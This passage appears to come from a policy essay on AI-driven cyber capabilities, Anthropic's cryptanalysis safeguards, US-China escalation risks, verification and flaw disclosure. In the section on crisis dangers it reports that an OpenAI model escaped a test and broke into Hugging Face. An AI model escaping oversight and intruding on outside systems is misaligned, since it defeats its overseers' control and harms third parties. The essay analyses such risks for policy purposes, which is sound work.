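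On December 8 Anthropic changed its rules and the safeguards on its strongest models. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* bans customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways to break widely used encryption, or to solve the mathematical problems that encryption depends on. The safeguards cover attacks on current encryption methods, their post-quantum replacements and the design of secure communication protocols.

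Customers can still add encryption to an app or fix bugs in encryption software. But the ban on developing attacks on encryption applies to everyone, including security researchers Anthropic has vetted. For ordinary software flaws, the company gives approved defenders more access than the public. The stricter rule for encryption makes some sense because defenders can often get a software flaw patched within weeks, while replacing an encryption method takes years.

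Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 6 in every 100,000 sessions on its Opus model. The blocked sessions will mostly belong to cryptographers, who are a small share of Claude's users, so that figure does not measure the harm to research. Anthropic concedes that the safeguards may block permitted work, including the design of new encryption and some research in number theory.

Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, says colleagues were already having trouble using leading models for ordinary academic work. He expects large companies such as Google to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He also thinks broad restrictions would make it harder to identify vulnerable systems and design secure replacements at a time when engineers need to do both.

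It is unclear whether the government influenced the ban. Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering limits on what commercial users could do, and Anthropic's ban is consistent with that. But Anthropic and OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards on December 5.

### Should the research wait?

The companies have announced the danger and withheld the methods. Publishing the methods now would let outside cryptographers check them and look for related weaknesses, but it would also help every intelligence service attack systems that will take years to replace. While the methods stay secret, operators have to trust the companies and the NSA about how urgent the problem is. Rivals can also infer from the warning that there is something to find, and the reports about elliptic curves help them narrow the search.

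Goldwasser accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that cryptography gets stronger when people try to break it, and that neither national borders nor a handful of laboratories can contain mathematical discoveries. If American researchers stop, adversaries may find the same weaknesses while defenders know less about them. Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement, though they also announced new limits on their models.

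Her argument has some support, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. In hacking tests, China's best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind released American ones. If Chinese developers were equally close in mathematics, they could find similar weaknesses during 2027, long before the 2030 deadline. The tests may understate the gap, because they measured a different skill and the American discoveries came from unreleased models.

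The case for delaying research is strongest if adversaries would otherwise steal the results. Suppose China needs two years to find a weakness itself, but could steal an American result within six months. If American companies delayed the research, defenders would gain 18 months to replace the most exposed systems. They could use that time even without knowing the weakness, because the government has already told them to replace those systems. But the delay would not protect recorded messages that must stay secret for decades, since China could still read them after two years.

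Some industry leaders favour stronger government control. Grubbs reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed government authority over sensitive cryptographic research and its publication. Microsoft's Brad Smith proposed that some dangerous capabilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. Neither man necessarily meant that the work should stop, since the government could continue it in secret.

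Reuters reported that the NSA was considering a rule that would let it see important findings first. Such a rule could help the agency warn defenders, but it would raise the same conflict of interest as its early access to new models. An attack that needs enormous computing power is close to Michael Hayden's original example of something "nobody but us" could exploit, so officials might be tempted to keep such an attack secret. However, China also has large computers and capable mathematicians.

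It makes more sense to delay research into attacks on methods that everyone is already abandoning than research on their replacements. People are already advised to stop using old elliptic curves, so finding another weakness in one adds little and creates another secret to steal. Weaknesses in a new lattice method are worth finding before billions of devices depend on the method. HAWK's designers, for example, could withdraw it before anyone had to replace it. Anthropic's ban restricts customers' research on both old and new methods, so it may prevent some of the work that defenders need most. If such restrictions lasted until federal agencies finished switching to the new methods, outside researchers could face them until 2035.

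## Can the rivals limit the competition?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has accepted a binding limit on finding software flaws, building models that exploit them or breaking into the other's networks, and a broad limit would be very hard to verify. Narrower measures have a better chance, especially those that would benefit each side even if the other cheated.

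### How one side's defence looks to the other

Scholars of international relations call the basic problem a *security dilemma*. When one state takes a step to protect itself, its rival feels less safe and responds, and both may end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI models that find software flaws make these preparations very hard to tell apart, because the same list of flaws can be used for repairs or attacks, and a foreign government cannot see who receives it.

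Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that governments also break into foreign networks to learn what attacks a rival is preparing. The purpose may be defensive, but the intrusion looks to the target like the start of an attack.

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, described the threat from American AI models in the journal of China's internet regulator. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find large numbers of flaws and carry out complex attacks, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, or mention China's own operations. In Cowhig's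 (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he also calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers".

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, had been blunter in June. He warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan software and critical systems with models like Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. According to AsiaOne, he said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others" and called it a national asset for both defence and attack.

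Both men had other reasons to sound alarmed. Zhou was presenting a rival product. Chen's ministry collects software flaws and employs hackers. The first danger he listed was AI-generated political rumours, so he was partly arguing for tighter control at home. But their fear has some basis, because Chinese companies could not join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos to look for weak points in Chinese infrastructure.

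American officials describe the same danger with the roles reversed. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

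If each government feels safe only when it is ahead, no agreement can satisfy both. Each side also has some real reason to fear the other. If American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, its operators want to be able to shut off American services during a conflict, and American planners presumably want similar options against China. Talks can correct misunderstandings about a rival's intentions, but they help less when the fears are justified.

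### Could AI make a crisis more dangerous?

The pressure to use access before losing it is most dangerous in a crisis. Suppose a military has three independent ways into a rival's air-defence network, and the crisis lasts four weeks. If the defenders have a 5 percent chance of closing each one in any week, the military has a less than 1 percent chance of losing all three. If AI raises the weekly figure to 30 percent, that chance rises to 44 percent. Commanders who were counting on that access would want to use it early, while diplomats were still negotiating.

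A military that can find a new way into a network within two days loses little by waiting. The temptation to act early is greatest when access would take months to regain, such as a foothold in a network with no internet connection.

AI also gives governments less time to decide. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into the hardest British test network. A government that discovers such an attack halfway through may have only a few hours to decide who is responsible and how to respond.

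Governments can blame the wrong party for a cyberattack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli who had coached them. In 2018, GRU hackers disguised the malware they used against the Winter Olympics to look North Korean. Mistaking individuals for a state and blaming the wrong state both become more likely when a few people with an open-weight model can carry out an attack that once required a state.

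An AI model could also start an incident that nobody ordered. The OpenAI model that escaped from a test in July broke into Hugging Face, an American company. If it had broken into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe that it was an accident. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI incident for a deliberate attack.

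Past cyber operations, however, have seldom led to armed conflict. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, in *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict Between Rival Antagonists* (2014), found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, and that most incidents were minor. States have sometimes used hacking instead of force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

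One reason cyberattacks do not escalate more often may be that people react differently to them. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), point to practical limits. An operation takes long preparation, the access may be gone when leaders want it, and the damage is usually limited and hard to predict. AI shortens the preparation and may make access more likely to be lost, but it does not make the damage much easier to predict.

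Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that hacking can relieve tension in ordinary times, but can encourage leaders to strike first in an acute crisis, when they already expect a war. This fits the evidence better than a general claim that cyber operations are safe or dangerous, because the record includes very few crises in which two nuclear powers were close to fighting. AI probably adds little to the risk that everyday spying will start a war. It could add more in a crisis such as a confrontation over Taiwan, because each side would have to guess what the other's footholds in its networks were for.

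### What governments have agreed

Four recent efforts bear on the competition, and none contains a legally binding limit on it.

| Effort | Who takes part | What they have to do | Written record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities (2015) | All UN members | Nothing legally binding; states "should" encourage reporting | An expert report that the General Assembly endorsed |
| Pall Mall Process (since 2024) | Britain, France and other states, with companies and researchers, but not China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Nothing legally binding; supporters promise to control how they buy and use hacking tools | A declaration and a code of practice |
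| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments | Hold talks and set up the channel | Brief passages in separate American and Chinese statements |
| Leaders' talks in Shenzhen (November 2026) | Trump and Xi | Nothing enforceable; a spoken understanding that humans stay involved in military decisions | No published text of that understanding |

Experts from twenty countries, including the United States, China and Russia, wrote the UN norm. Under it, states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. It does not forbid stockpiling vulnerabilities, set a deadline for reporting them or specify who should receive a report. The United States can therefore cite its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and China its two-day reporting rule, as evidence that they comply, although both let intelligence services use flaws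 before anyone fixes them. The norm gives diplomats wording that all the rivals have accepted, but it has not required any of them to change much.

The Pall Mall Process deals with the market for spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. Its 2025 code of practice asks governments to supervise their own use of such tools and to hold irresponsible sellers accountable. Twenty-one states supported the code at its launch. The United States did not, but later said it would sign. The code may discourage some Western purchases from disreputable brokers, but Operation Zero, the Russian broker, sells to a government that has made no commitment under the code. Rules for sellers also have little effect on someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro for free.

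#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

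Mythos helped revive the talks. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. The two presidents then agreed to start an official dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

In September, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use that term, but Xinhua's English text says "AI".

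It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A working-level arrangement may still be useful. Wang Zichen, an official at a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on such contacts suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

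The promise from the November talks in Shenzhen sounded stronger, but less of it was put in writing. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. Voice of America reported that neither side's written statements included this, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

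The understanding would probably not restrict most offensive cyber operations. A hidden foothold in a water company's network is hardly a "major military operation". People chose the targets and approved the main steps in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group, so even an attack carried out mostly by a model could comply with the rule.

The two governments also want different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat AI in the earlier dialogue as one part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States treated it as a specialised matter of national security. Beijing may therefore see more value than Washington does in a meeting that changes little. Russia, Iran and North Korea are not part of these talks.

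### Why a broad limit is hard to verify

Nuclear arms control relied on objects that inspectors could count. The New START treaty, for example, allowed the United States and Russia to make up to 18 inspections of each other's nuclear bases a year. An AI model is a set of files that can be copied. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on an ordinary hard drive, so a government could delete one copy in front of inspectors and secretly keep another.

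Training a frontier model is easier to monitor because it requires large data centres full of advanced chips. But a limit on new training would not affect existing models. It might also miss smaller training runs, such as those Z.ai and Moonshot credit for much of their models' recent improvement.

A limit on stockpiles of software flaws would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to see the flaws to count them, and could then report or exploit them. A government could instead publish a digital fingerprint of each flaw, a short code that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets the government prove later that it knew of the flaw when it published the code. However, the fingerprints would not prove that the government had declared every flaw it held.

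Spying is also an obstacle to limits, because governments accept it as normal. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. In 2015, after hackers stole the personnel records of millions of American government workers, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." A government that expects to go on spying won't agree to stay out of foreign networks. It could promise not to commit sabotage, but the access it uses for spying may also work for sabotage, so discovering that access would not prove it had broken its promise.

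Tests intended for defence can also be useful for attack. To learn whether a model could break into a power company, a government has to build a realistic network and help the model perform as well as it can, which leaves the government with a practice range and a tested attack tool. This complicates one aim of the new dialogue. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing ways to keep a model from escaping a test would be safer than comparing ways to measure how well it hacks.

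### Incident hotlines

Hotlines do not require inspections, but they work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States and Russia set up a cyber hotline in 2013, and the White House used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning, but it is hard to tell whether it had any effect.

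Company employees would probably be the first to know about an AI incident. If a model escaped from an American laboratory and entered a Chinese network, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company had noticed and told the government. The channel for such warnings therefore depends on domestic reporting rules. It would also be more reliable if run by permanent officials rather than political appointees, who leave when the administration changes.

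The government receiving the warning might suspect that "accident" was a cover story. The sender could be more credible if it also shared information that would help remove the intruder, such as the stolen passwords and the addresses of the computers the model was using, because a government that had ordered the attack would lose its access by sharing them. The information would help the victim even if the attack was deliberate, though it would not prove the sender's innocence.

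### Targets that both sides leave alone

The UN experts' report also says that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in violation of international law. A state that gains a foothold in such infrastructure without damaging it may not be breaking this norm. In 2021 President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits. The list covered so much of the economy, from food to finance, that keeping to it would have meant giving up a large share of offensive operations.

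A narrower promise from 2015 appeared to have some success. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets to help its own companies compete, or knowingly support such theft. The security company FireEye later recorded far fewer successful break-ins by Chinese groups. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and FireEye also credited reforms of China's military and the public exposure of its hackers. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement may have reinforced a change that China was already making for its own reasons.

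Nuclear command systems are a better subject for a new promise of restraint, because each side has a strong interest in the other keeping control of its weapons. Even an intruder who only wanted information could make the owner fear it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. The Lima statement gives the two governments a precedent for treating nuclear weapons separately.

Even this promise would be hard to define. James Acton points out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites and other systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An army fighting a conventional war might want to disable these systems, so the two sides would have to decide whether they were off limits. They could start with systems that have only a nuclear purpose, though they may be reluctant to tell each other which systems those are.

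### Disclosing flaws in shared software

Both countries depend on the Linux kernel and many other free programs, so both benefit when someone fixes them. Whether a government should disclose a particular flaw depends partly on the chance *p* that its rival has it too. If the flaw is worth *G* for spying and would cause damage *L* if the rival used it first, keeping it is worth *G* − *pL* on average. Disclosing it is better when *p* is greater than *G*/*L*, provided that disclosure leads to a prompt fix.

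If a flaw is worth 10 to the agency that keeps it and would cause damage of 40 in a rival's hands, the agency should disclose it when the chance that the rival has it is above 25 percent. In the earlier hypothetical example, two similar models had 75 percent of the flaws they found in common. Disclosing flaws that models find easily can therefore make sense even without an agreement or trust between the two sides. For a flaw that only one side is likely to find, an agreement would be fragile, because nobody can see when a government keeps a flaw secret.

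The calculation assumes that officials give full weight to damage at home. An intelligence agency benefits from a secret flaw, while hospitals and companies suffer much of the damage, so the agency may underestimate *L*. Departments that represent those victims need a real vote in the decision.

The two governments could each report flaws to the people who maintain the software, without exchanging them directly. China's 2021 rule already lets researchers report to a foreign maker, but the ministry's treatment of Alibaba over Log4j gave companies a reason to hesitate. Beijing could say publicly that it will not punish anyone for telling a foreign maintainer first. Washington could promise that the NSA will not use flaws submitted to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, before a patch exists. Outsiders could not fully verify either promise, but Chinese companies would notice a new punishment,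 and a leak or a captured exploit might expose American misuse.

Maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, so disclosure would help most if it came with money for repairs. Either government could fund the repairs without the other's agreement.
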